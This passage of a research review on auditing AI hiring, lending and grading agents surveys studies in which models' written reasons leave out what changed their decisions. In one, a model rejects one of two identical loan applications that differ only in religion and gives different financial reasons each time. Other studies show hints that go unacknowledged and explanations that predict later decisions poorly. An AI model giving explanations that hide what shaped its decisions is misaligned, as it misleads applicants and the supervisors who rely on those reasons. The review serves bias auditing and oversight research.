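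Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses the same two kinds of job to explain how a vendor's tools could look fair in a combined audit. The full study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, covered about 4 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the tools recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.90. Of the positions the researchers could assess separately, 10.6 percent had a statistically significant ratio below four-fifths for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications.

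Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each of its models. Its tools, which were not language models, scored people on how they played online games. The researchers compared groups of real applicants rather than matched pairs, so the results don't show that race itself affected any recommendation. But matched pairs would have been hard to build, because a record of someone's play has no name or college to change. Testers can find bias with matched pairs only if they can identify the relevant detail and change it, so the company should also calculate impact ratios for every job.

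Matched-pair results can hide differences between jobs in the same way. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested each résumé with 80 Indian names and found no overall difference in scores. But it warns that differences may remain for particular combinations of model and job, and recommends testing the model and the decision rule together for each kind of job.

A tool can also pass because it is bad at evaluating people. An agent that gives everyone 7 out of 10 will never produce a flipped pair. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience. The company can check for this by including some résumés the agent should clearly reject, such as a chef's application for the analyst job or one stuffed with keywords from the advertisement.

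An agent that rejects nearly everyone will also show little bias in its pass rates. Karvonen and Marks found that Claude 4 Sonnet turned down almost every candidate under the top-10-percent rule, so they used an older Claude model for that test. Including more files near the pass mark makes flips more likely and bias easier to find. The company should still report the gap for its normal mix of applicants, because a test made up of borderline cases exaggerates how often the bias changes a decision.

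### Whether asking for reasons changes the decisions

The reasons an agent writes before its verdict can change the verdict. Asking for them could therefore reduce bias, for example by drawing attention to relevant experience, or increase it by prompting the agent to elaborate on a biased first impression.

The two studies that tested this had different results. With the Meta description in the prompt, Karvonen and Marks found no measurable racial bias in the three commercial models when the models had to reason briefly before answering, whereas their yes-or-no answers showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The bias returned when the researchers added the top-10-percent rule, although that test used the older Claude model.

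Tan and colleagues asked their 18 models to explain each decision in two or three sentences before making it. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose slightly, from 6.5 points to 7.2 when the models compared two résumés, and from 6.3 to 7.2 when they scored résumés separately. Some models became less biased and others more so, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was significant. These results give only weak support to the paper's statement that asking for explanations "may amplify bias".

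Brief reasoning may help some models in some settings, but the company can't count on it, or assume that a test without reasoning applies to an agent that reasons. Gao and colleagues allowed only one-word answers and turned off hidden reasoning in models that had it, so the gaps they measured might be larger or smaller for an agent that writes a page before deciding.

The company can find out by running the same pairs with and without a request for reasons. Suppose the flips are 70 to 35 without reasons and 50 to 40 with them. The gap falls from 3.5 points to 1.0, and only the larger gap is statistically significant. But if chance affects the two sets of runs independently, the drop of 2.5 points has a margin of error of about 2.7, so the company would need more pairs before it could credit the reasons with reducing the bias.

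### People and machines on the same files

The company is choosing between an agent and its managers, so ideally it would give both the same matched pairs. Gao and colleagues come close to this comparison because they copied the design of Kline and colleagues' field experiment. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.1 points in favor of white names matches the overall gap among human employers in that experiment, though Gao and colleagues prefer to compare it with a 1.6-point figure for gaps within the same employer. Most of the later models had smaller gaps than either human figure.

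This suggests that in a simple test, many language models respond to names no more strongly than large employers do. But it is weak evidence about any particular choice between people and software, because the employers received complete applications in the course of ordinary business, while the models read short, structured profiles for different vacancies. The gaps of up to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found also show how much a simple test can miss.

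Anzenberg and colleagues had language models score about 10,000 real job applications that people had already decided on. The impact ratio for the racial group that fared worst ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model. The models saw no names, and the groups may have differed in qualifications, so these ratios don't isolate bias. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and its own product had the best ratio, 0.96.

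The main results don't include an impact ratio for the human decisions, so they can't show whether people treated the groups more equally than the models did. The study also measured accuracy by how well each model predicted which applicants employers had interviewed or hired, so a model that copied the employers' biases could look more accurate.

Tan and colleagues also showed the résumés to 32 volunteers, who could identify the applicants' sex and ethnicity almost perfectly once they had seen all the added details. People can therefore pick up the same clues as the models, but the volunteers didn't choose whom to hire, so the study doesn't show whether those clues would have affected their decisions.

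The company therefore still has to test its own managers. If managers read 200 files in each version, no manager sees both versions of a file, and about 25 percent of the files succeed, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 12 points. If an agent decides the two versions differently in 10 percent of pairs, the company could detect a gap of about 6 points with the same 200 files, and it could easily run thousands more. Several insurers could pool their managers' decisions to measure a smaller human bias, but the result would be an average that might not describe any one insurer.

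## Check whether the stated reasons name what changed the decision

In the company's invented test, naming a historically Black college lowered the agent's pass rate by 3.5 percentage points. A supervisor who reads only the agent's reasons will miss this unless those reasons mention colleges. Researchers have looked for such omissions since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to test questions, such as a claim that an expert favored a particular answer. These features changed language models' answers, but the models' written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts this history and extends the test to 12 open-weight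 models, most of them newer. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent.

### What the newer studies of hints add

Part of the apparent improvement comes from how acknowledgment was tested. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Anthropic's study and 75 percent in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. Two ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses also gave averages of 70 and 83 percent. The rate varied with the kind of hint too: it was 79 percent for a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36 percent for a claim that the model had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation.

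Which text people read also matters, because these models first write a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user that mentions the hint less often. In Young's keyword search, about 87 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 29 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55 percent of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint and the final answer left it out, while the reverse happened in 0.5 percent. The insurance company should therefore ask its vendor for the full chain of thought, because a short explanation written for the applicant will probably leave out more.

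Telling an agent to disclose everything that influences it can increase disclosure, but it can also produce false reports. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this on 11 models, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 21 percent of trials. That rate includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to disclose. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100 percent, but also led them to report hints in 68 percent of trials that contained none. The same instruction lowered their accuracy by 16 points and made them follow the hints more often. An insurance company that orders its agent to report any influence of race may therefore get such reports in files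 where race didn't affect the decision.

Evaluator agents often get information by opening files or calling other software, and this seems to make their reasoning more likely to omit what influenced a decision. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026) asked 15 open-weight models about disputed questions, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. The models learned the user's political or ethical leanings from the user's message or through a tool, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. When answers followed the user's preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to state a decision to follow it if the information came through a tool. The same was true if the model had to infer the preference.

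An agent that opens a résumé and infers the applicant's race from their college is in both of these situations, although nobody has shown that the result for a user's politics also holds for an applicant's race. Gema and colleagues also told the models to explain how each source had affected the answer. This narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models left out more of what they had learned from messages.

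Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. They argue that a short text can't describe everything a network computes, so an omission may only make an explanation incomplete. They had three small models produce many explanations for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had about a 90 percent chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 explanations. The other two models had less than a 50 percent chance. When the hint was in the formatting or metadata, extra explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention.

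This is weaker support than it appears, because generating more explanations raises the chance that at least one mentions the hint. If each explanation independently had a 7.6 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.924^16, or about 72 percent, but the accountant receives only one explanation.

Zaman and Srivastava have a better argument. They found that a hint can affect a decision partly through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, the name of a college might lead the agent to write "limited forecasting experience." Such reasoning helps produce the decision, and it might still help people predict other decisions. But the accountant wouldn't learn from it that her college had mattered, whether we call the reasoning unfaithful or incomplete.

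### How to search for unverbalized bias

A researcher who plants a hint knows what to look for in the reasoning. A company that reads real résumés doesn't, because any of hundreds of details could matter. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search as follows:

1. Software sorts the files into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 files and proposes attributes that might affect a decision, such as sex, religion or a formal writing style. It doesn't see the evaluator's decisions.
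2. A language model makes two versions of each file, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. Another check discards attributes whose versions differ in unintended ways.
3. The evaluator decides on the original files and gives its reasons. If these cite an attribute more than 30 percent of the time, the software drops it, since anyone reading the reasons could already see it.
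4. The evaluator decides on both versions of about 200 files, then on larger batches. McNemar's test shows whether the attribute shifts decisions, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of attributes. Testing stops early if the evidence is already strong or is very unlikely to become so.
5. A language model reads the reasons for the flipped pairs only. If they cite the attribute in more than 30 percent of those pairs, the software drops it. Any attribute that remains and has a significant effect is an unverbalized bias.

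An attribute counts as cited only if it is part of the agent's argument about the decision. An agent that mentions the accountant's college only when summarizing her résumé hasn't cited it.

In the company's example, the verdict flipped in 105 of the 1,000 pairs. Suppose that in 8 of those 105 pairs, the reasons for at least one version cite the college. That is 7.6 percent, far below the threshold, so the college is an unverbalized bias. The other 895 pairs are excluded because the verdict stayed the same, so there was no change to explain.

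Some of the 105 flips may have happened by chance, and a chance flip has no cause to cite. Because chance flips split about evenly, they could account for at most about 70 of the 105. Even if all 8 citations were among the other 35, the citation rate would be 23 percent, still below the threshold.

Suppose a second agent has the same 70-to-35 split but cites the college in 60 of the flipped pairs, or 57 percent. The search would not report an unverbalized bias, although the college hurts applicants just as much. Unlike the first agent's bias, this one could be found by a supervisor reading the stated reasons.

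### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: two of Google's Gemma models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whom to interview for a software engineering job, which loans to approve and which students to admit. The researchers reused the résumés from Karvonen and Marks and used synthetic loan and admissions files.

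| Task | Whom the unverbalized bias favored | Models affected | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Lending | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Lending | Racial or ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Lending | Members of minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
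| Lending | Applicants with better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Lending | Applicants who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial or ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

About a third of the gaps have margins of error that include zero, so the smaller ones deserve some caution. But every unverbalized gap by sex favored women, and every one by race or ethnicity favored minority applicants. Karvonen and Marks found much the same with realistic prompts.

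The preferences for Spanish, good English and formal writing are the most useful results for an auditor, because a standard test of race and sex would miss them. The job description didn't ask for any language. A lender that rewards polished English could disadvantage immigrants without considering where applicants were born, and its loan officers wouldn't learn of this from the stated reasons.

Training a model to reason at length didn't help much. In the lending task, the search found the same number of unverbalized biases in QwQ-32B, which had such training, as in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without it.

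For example, two loan applications had identical financial details and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't give religion as a factor in either explanation, and a loan officer who saw only one of them would probably be satisfied.

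Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often. Its reasons cited religion in 12.4 percent of the flipped cases.

Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related attribute in 6 percent of its ordinary responses, while Grok cited it in 67.5 percent. Grok described one applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name." It sometimes counted such facts in an applicant's favor in admissions, but in lending it called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting."

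That openness doesn't show that race had no influence. In admissions, the search found no unverbalized biases in Grok largely because it dropped 87 percent of the proposed attributes at the third step, before measuring their effects. The search also counts a model as citing an attribute when the model calls it irrelevant. It could therefore drop an attribute that the model dismissed but was influenced by, without reporting a problem. Such a false denial would mislead an applicant more than silence would. The insurance company should test the effect of race, sex and college on every agent, however often the agent's reasons mention them.

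### How far to trust the search

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or penalize applicants with particular attributes. In 40 tests they told it not to mention the preference in its reasoning, and in another 40 they told it to state the preference. The method caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases, each with the right direction, and correctly flagged none of the 40 stated ones, for an overall accuracy of 92.5 percent. It missed six because the model that read the reasons mistook ordinary financial language for a mention of the attribute. These results may be somewhat optimistic, since a preference that a model follows on instruction could be easier to detect than one it acquired in training.

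The search's results also vary from run to run. In five runs of the lending task on one model, it found a bias related to sex every time and a bias related to English in four of them, so a company that finds nothing in one run should run it again.

The automatically written versions are the weakest part of the method. The quality check rejected 42 percent of the proposed attributes because their versions changed too much else, and some faulty versions probably got through. In the loan example, the applicant was named Miguel Garcia and the added sentence gave him a Hindu affiliation. A model might respond to that unusual combination as well as to the religion. The company can reduce this risk by having someone read a sample of the pairs, particularly the flipped ones.

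The search can also miss reasons that cite a proxy. Suppose the company tests for sex bias by changing only the accountant's first name and pronouns, and the agent complains about time spent coaching a girls' track team only when the name is a woman's. The search could find no mention of sex, but an attentive supervisor might notice the remark about the team. In such cases, the search overstates what a reader would miss. But few readers would notice if a phrase like "communication style" stood in for sex.

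The search can't find a bias involving an attribute that nobody proposes, so the company should suggest some itself, such as historically Black colleges. The company still has to decide whether an attribute should count.

### When AI judges compare written work

AI judges also give explanations that leave out what influenced their decisions. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two short stories, and to give a brief reason. They attached a false label to each text and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second was dated 1950, but 42 percent of the time when the dates were reversed. Neither judge's explanations ever mentioned a label.

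*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up that used six judges and more kinds of labels. The table shows some of its results.

| Judge | Work | Labels swapped | Shift in verdicts, in points | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 and 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 2025 and 1950 | 37 | 46% |
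| Qwen3 235B | Stories | Educated and uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | Human and AI author | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | Black and white author | 3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Stories | Male and female author | 2 | 0% |

The researchers calculated each shift as the change in how often the judge picked the first text. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the number of changed verdicts may have been higher. The researchers also averaged mentions over all explanations instead of only those for flipped pairs, so the rate for flipped pairs could have been higher too. But it was still low for Qwen's judgments of stories. At least 74 of its 100 pairs must have flipped, so at most 18 percent of the explanations for those pairs could have mentioned the author's education.

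It can be sensible to consider the date when judging a factual answer, because knowledge advances. It is harder to see why a story should win for being written in 2025. In either case, if the date affected the decision, the judge's stated reasons should include it.

Qwen often commented on race, but its verdicts hardly changed. This is the reverse of the usual problem, in which a judge's stated reasons leave out something that changed its verdict. A supervisor who searched for racial terms would flag Qwen and pass Claude 3 Haiku, whose verdicts on stories moved by 71 points even though its reasons did not mention the dates.

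Across the six judges, labels for the author's sex shifted verdicts by no more than 6 points and labels for ethnicity by no more than 8, with no consistent direction. This is encouraging, but a bare statement that an author is Black or female is an easy test, because developers have good reason to train models to ignore it and the clues to an author's identity in a real essay are subtler.

### Making the judge fix its evidence first

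If a judge can always justify the verdict it is biased toward, one remedy is to make it collect evidence before it decides. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests this on document summaries. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supported by quotations, and is not allowed to give a verdict yet. It then scores each criterion using only those notes, which it can no longer change. The summary with the highest total wins.

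They compared this with asking for a verdict directly and with asking the judge to consider the same four criteria without fixing any notes. In most tests the two summaries said the same thing in different words, so a good judge would have little reason to prefer either. In one test, the judge first saw false labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from older software, and then saw the correct labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model, and those with criteria alone changed it 76 to 82 percent. With fixed notes, the rate fell to 5 to 22 percent.

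Criteria alone could increase the bias. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone, its share of wins rose by 4 to 11 points with direct verdicts, 8 to 14 points with criteria alone, and at most 2 points with fixed notes. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that the judge can reward an assertive tone under headings such as "fluency".

These results come from five small models and are reported without margins of error. The drop in changed verdicts is partly due to the method itself, since a judge that may use only its notes has little room to react to a new label. The judge could also see the labels while it wrote the notes, so the labels could have affected which passages it quoted.

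The insurance company already plans to have its agent rate each criterion and quote the résumé. It should have the agent choose the quotations first, from a copy without the name or college, and have a separate run assign the ratings from those quotations alone. The quotations could still reveal a woman's college or her track team, so the matched-pair test remains necessary.

### Grading and peer review

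Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, reports that leading economics journals have begun using the AI tool Refine.ink to check the technical quality of submissions. He didn't test that tool, but asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen."

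All three models gave different scores to identical texts. The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but for one document, Claude's scores differed by up to 0.85 points depending on the filename. That was almost half the gap between the documents it rated best and worst.

The direction of the name's effect also depended on the document. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey," but scored a book extract 0.35 points lower. Averaged across all four texts, the difference was only 0.05, so an editor who tested only the average could conclude that the name hardly mattered. Popov asked for a number without reasons, so we can't tell from his results whether a written review would have mentioned the filename.

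Evidence is mixed on whether authors' reputations affect AI referees' scores. *When AI reviews science* (2026) found that telling two AI referees that a paper came from a prestigious source raised its score by 0.25 points on average, while a low-prestige source lowered it by 0.72. The penalty affected 88 percent of the papers in that group, including some of the best. But *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that an author's identity had minimal effect. The two studies used different cues, which may explain part of the disagreement. A journal can easily avoid the question by removing names, institutions and filenames before giving the model the paper.

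Removing them doesn't make the reviews reliable. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, the models also missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures the researchers had not supplied. An editor can catch an invented figure by opening the manuscript. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that a paper's wording can change the outcome of an AI review even when the research stays the same, and this effect is harder to catch. A reviewer that calls a paper "unclear" may have found a gap in the argument or may be reacting to the prose of someone who learned English as an adult. The editor could have the paper rewritten in a different style and see whether the complaint disappears.

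Grading has the same problem, and hiding students' names helps less. According to *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), earlier research shows that language models can infer students' identities from their essays and favor standard academic English. Writing teachers may want to grade some features of style, but mathematics teachers usually don't. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out to test whether style distorts scores in mathematics and programming as well as essays.

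There is less direct evidence about race in grading. In one demonstration, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, attributing it once to a "White" student and once to a "Black" one. The essay got a higher score and different feedback when it was attributed to the "White" student. A school would need to repeat the comparison with many essays before drawing a conclusion. If the scores shifted, the school should then compare the feedback on the two versions of each essay. Each comment might look like ordinary advice to the student who receives it, and only the comparison would show that the same essay had received different advice.

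Speech carries cues that a transcript doesn't show. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) changed features of recordings, such as volume and the silence around the speech, and found that AI judges' preferences shifted, but the judges seldom mentioned the change in their explanations. One judge never used words such as "loud" or "quiet," although volume affected its verdicts. A school that uses an AI judge to grade oral exams, or an employer that uses one to score video interviews, should test it on the same answer at different volumes before relying on its comments about delivery.

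## Find out how well self-explanations predict later decisions

An agent's stated reasons can leave out the accountant's college and still be informative about other things. If they show that the agent gives a lot of weight to forecasting experience, a supervisor can guess how it will treat the next applicant who has more of it. This is the best argument for stated reasons, and researchers can measure its strength by checking whether people who read the reasons guess later decisions better than people who don't.

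### The share of errors an explanation removes

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. Their test works as follows:

1. A model decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers pick another real case from the same dataset that differs in only one or two details.
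3. A language model acting as the predictor sees both cases and the decision on the original one. It guesses what the decision on the new case will be.
4. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation.
5. The model under test decides the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

They then calculate what they call the normalized simulatability gain:

Gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

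Suppose explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 percent to 80 percent. The gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or one third. The predictor now makes 20 errors in every 100 guesses instead of 30, so the explanations removed a third of its errors. A gain of 1 means they removed every error, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative number means they made the guesses worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The tasks included predicting whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave a company, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Every model's explanations helped five predictors anticipate its decisions, removing between 11 and 37 percent of their errors on average. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent,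 which means 35 percent fewer errors. These predictors were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar experiment that also included human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

The size of the gain depends on the predictor. When the decision stayed the same, the three weaker predictors wrongly expected it to change 30 to 39 percent of the time, and reading the explanation roughly halved that rate. Part of the gain therefore comes from correcting a tendency to expect changes that don't happen. The two strongest predictors showed less of this tendency, and explanations removed only about a quarter of their errors.

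### How much comes from self-knowledge

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it came from someone who knew nothing about the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced explanations from models in five families, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, with explanations from models in other families that had made the same decisions. The models' own explanations removed 30 to 36 percent of the predictor's errors, and the substitutes removed 28 to 33 percent. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

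One example shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude emphasized low pay, a junior position, age and education. The researchers then switched to an employee with longer service and more education. All five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's new answer correctly after reading its own explanation, but all five got that same answer wrong after reading Claude's.

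Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. They may be right, but the substitute explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a competent account of why anyone might reach that decision. People in the self-report experiments likewise often relied on common sense about what influences them. Common sense is least useful for finding a bias, because nobody expects the name of a college to change how an agent reads a work history.

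### When explanations mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 13 to 15 percent of cases for the two smallest models they list, and in 6 to 9 percent for the larger ones. Some of those guesses would have been wrong even without the explanation.

The clearest example involves the victims' sex. GPT-5.2 had to choose what a car should do when going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A reader of the original explanation would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered. However, each model answered each version only once, so chance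 could have played a part.

Explanations were least useful in moral dilemmas like this one, where they reduced predictors' errors by an average of 6 percent, compared with 43 percent in a task about diabetes. On the dilemmas, explanations from Google's Gemma 3 12B increased predictors' errors by 30 percent.

The income task was more reassuring. Highly misleading explanations were about as common when the two people differed in sex, race or age as when they didn't. They were 40 to 60 percent more common when the people differed in education (the paper gives two figures), and 25 to 30 percent more common when they differed in occupation. Mayne and colleagues infer that misleading explanations arise mostly because complicated judgments are hard to describe, rather than from an effort to hide social bias.

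### How explanations can predict well and still hide a bias

That result can be consistent with the discovery of unverbalized biases in hiring, lending and admissions, because Mayne and colleagues averaged over every detail that might differ, while the search for unverbalized bias looked at one detail at a time. The company's invented test shows how the same explanations can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

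Suppose the company repeats the experiment with 1,000 pairs of real applications, 100 of which differ in college, among other things. Explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, removing 100 of its 300 errors. In the company's matched-pair test, changing the college flipped about one decision in ten, so it would flip about 10 here. If the explanations also helped the predictor catch all 10, its accuracy would rise only from 80 to 81 percent, and the share of errors removed from 33 to 37 percent. That difference would be easy to miss in a published average.

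Now suppose the company calculates the gain only for its 1,000 matched pairs, which differ only in the college. A predictor who always expects the same decision for both members of a pair is right 895 times and wrong 105 times. The agent's reasons cited the college in 8 of those 105 pairs. Even if reading the reasons led the predictor to correct all 8 and make no new mistakes, the gain would be 8/105, or 7.6 percent. The company should therefore ask for the gain on each protected attribute and proxy separately, and shouldn't accept an overall average as evidence about bias.

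The result for sex and race in the income task is also weaker than it sounds. It compares how often predictors went wrong, not whether the explanations mentioned either trait. If changing a person's sex rarely changes the answer, predictors who expect no change will usually be right, even if the explanations conceal the exceptions. The task also gives a model little reason to avoid mentioning sex or race, since both helped predict income in 1994, when the data were collected. Mayne and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that explanations are less faithful where training gives models an incentive to misstate their reasons. Hiring is a likely example. They also warn that an average may not give enough assurance where a single failure is serious.

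### When the cause is unexpected

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less favorable result. They started with prompts mostly from real users and had an AI agent look for strange responses. To find out what had caused the behavior, the agent edited each prompt, usually in 5 to 15 ways, and collected 30 new responses to each version. The researchers then asked other models to predict which edits would change the behavior. Self-explanations from the two models they tested didn't help any of the five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8.

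In one of their examples, a model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, but its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The same bias could easily occur in recruitment, where an agent that picks the best of 14 applicants might favor whoever comes first and cite that person's forecasting skills. The company can check for this by shuffling the list.

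Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they studied odd behavior in open-ended tasks, while Mayne and colleagues used simple decisions about facts in a table. The selection of cases probably matters too, because Karvonen and colleagues looked for strange responses, which an ordinary explanation was unlikely to predict. Their test is therefore a harsh measure of everyday usefulness, but it is appropriate for an auditor, who is also looking for causes that nobody would guess.

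They also disagree with Mayne and colleagues about self-knowledge. They trained two models to predict the effects of edits, giving each equal amounts of data about itself and the other. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found may depend on the task. The accountant's application falls between a table and an open-ended task. Rating applicants on a few agreed criteria would bring it closer to a table, where explanations have done better.

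### Whether models can report the weights they use

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested self-reports more directly by giving models preferences that the researchers already knew. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model couldn't work out his preferences from common sense.

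The researchers then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The examples showed which option each one chose but never stated the weights. To check what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 5,000 new choices and calculated the weights that best explained them. The correlation between these weights and the intended ones was 0.84 for one model and 0.87 for the other.

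The researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, in separate conversations where the models couldn't see their earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which hadn't learned the new preferences, gave answers almost unrelated to those weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models therefore had some information about their own preferences, although nobody had described those preferences to them.

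In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report weights accurately, using the correct answers for half of the decision-makers, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Both are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. Morris also worked on the Plunkett study.

The third experiment tested whether this training also helped with preferences the models already had. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Training on the original decision-makers raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the earlier experiments because ordinary preferences are easier to guess. A model that prefers large condos for its characters can report this correctly just by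 knowing that most people like them.

Training a model to have a preference might also train it to describe that preference, so Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models inspect their own workings. They tested only decisions that weigh a few attributes, so training in self-explanation might not help with other kinds of reasoning.

As in the research on people, the main limitation for the insurance company is that the questions listed the attributes, so the models didn't have to identify what was influencing them. The company could add the college to the list, but it should compare the model's answer with its matched-pair results, because a developer may have trained the model to report that colleges and race don't count.

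### Training explanations to match decisions

Developers usually train a model by scoring one answer at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this method can't detect many failures because they are conflicts between two answers that each look fine alone. A model can learn to describe its policy well and to answer requests well without learning to make the two agree. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, stated that it would not respond to requests that invoked discriminatory stereotypes, then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

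Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, tried to fix this by rewarding the model when its explanation and its behavior agreed. They could do so by changing either one:

- Training the explanations made the model's stated rules better predictors of which requests it would refuse. The gain, on the same measure that Mayne and colleagues use, rose from −0.09 to 0.81.
- Training the behavior made the model follow its stated rules more closely. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15 percent to 0.5 percent, but the gain from its explanations was −0.29.
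- Training both gave a gain of 0.66 and cut successful harmful requests to 3.5 percent.

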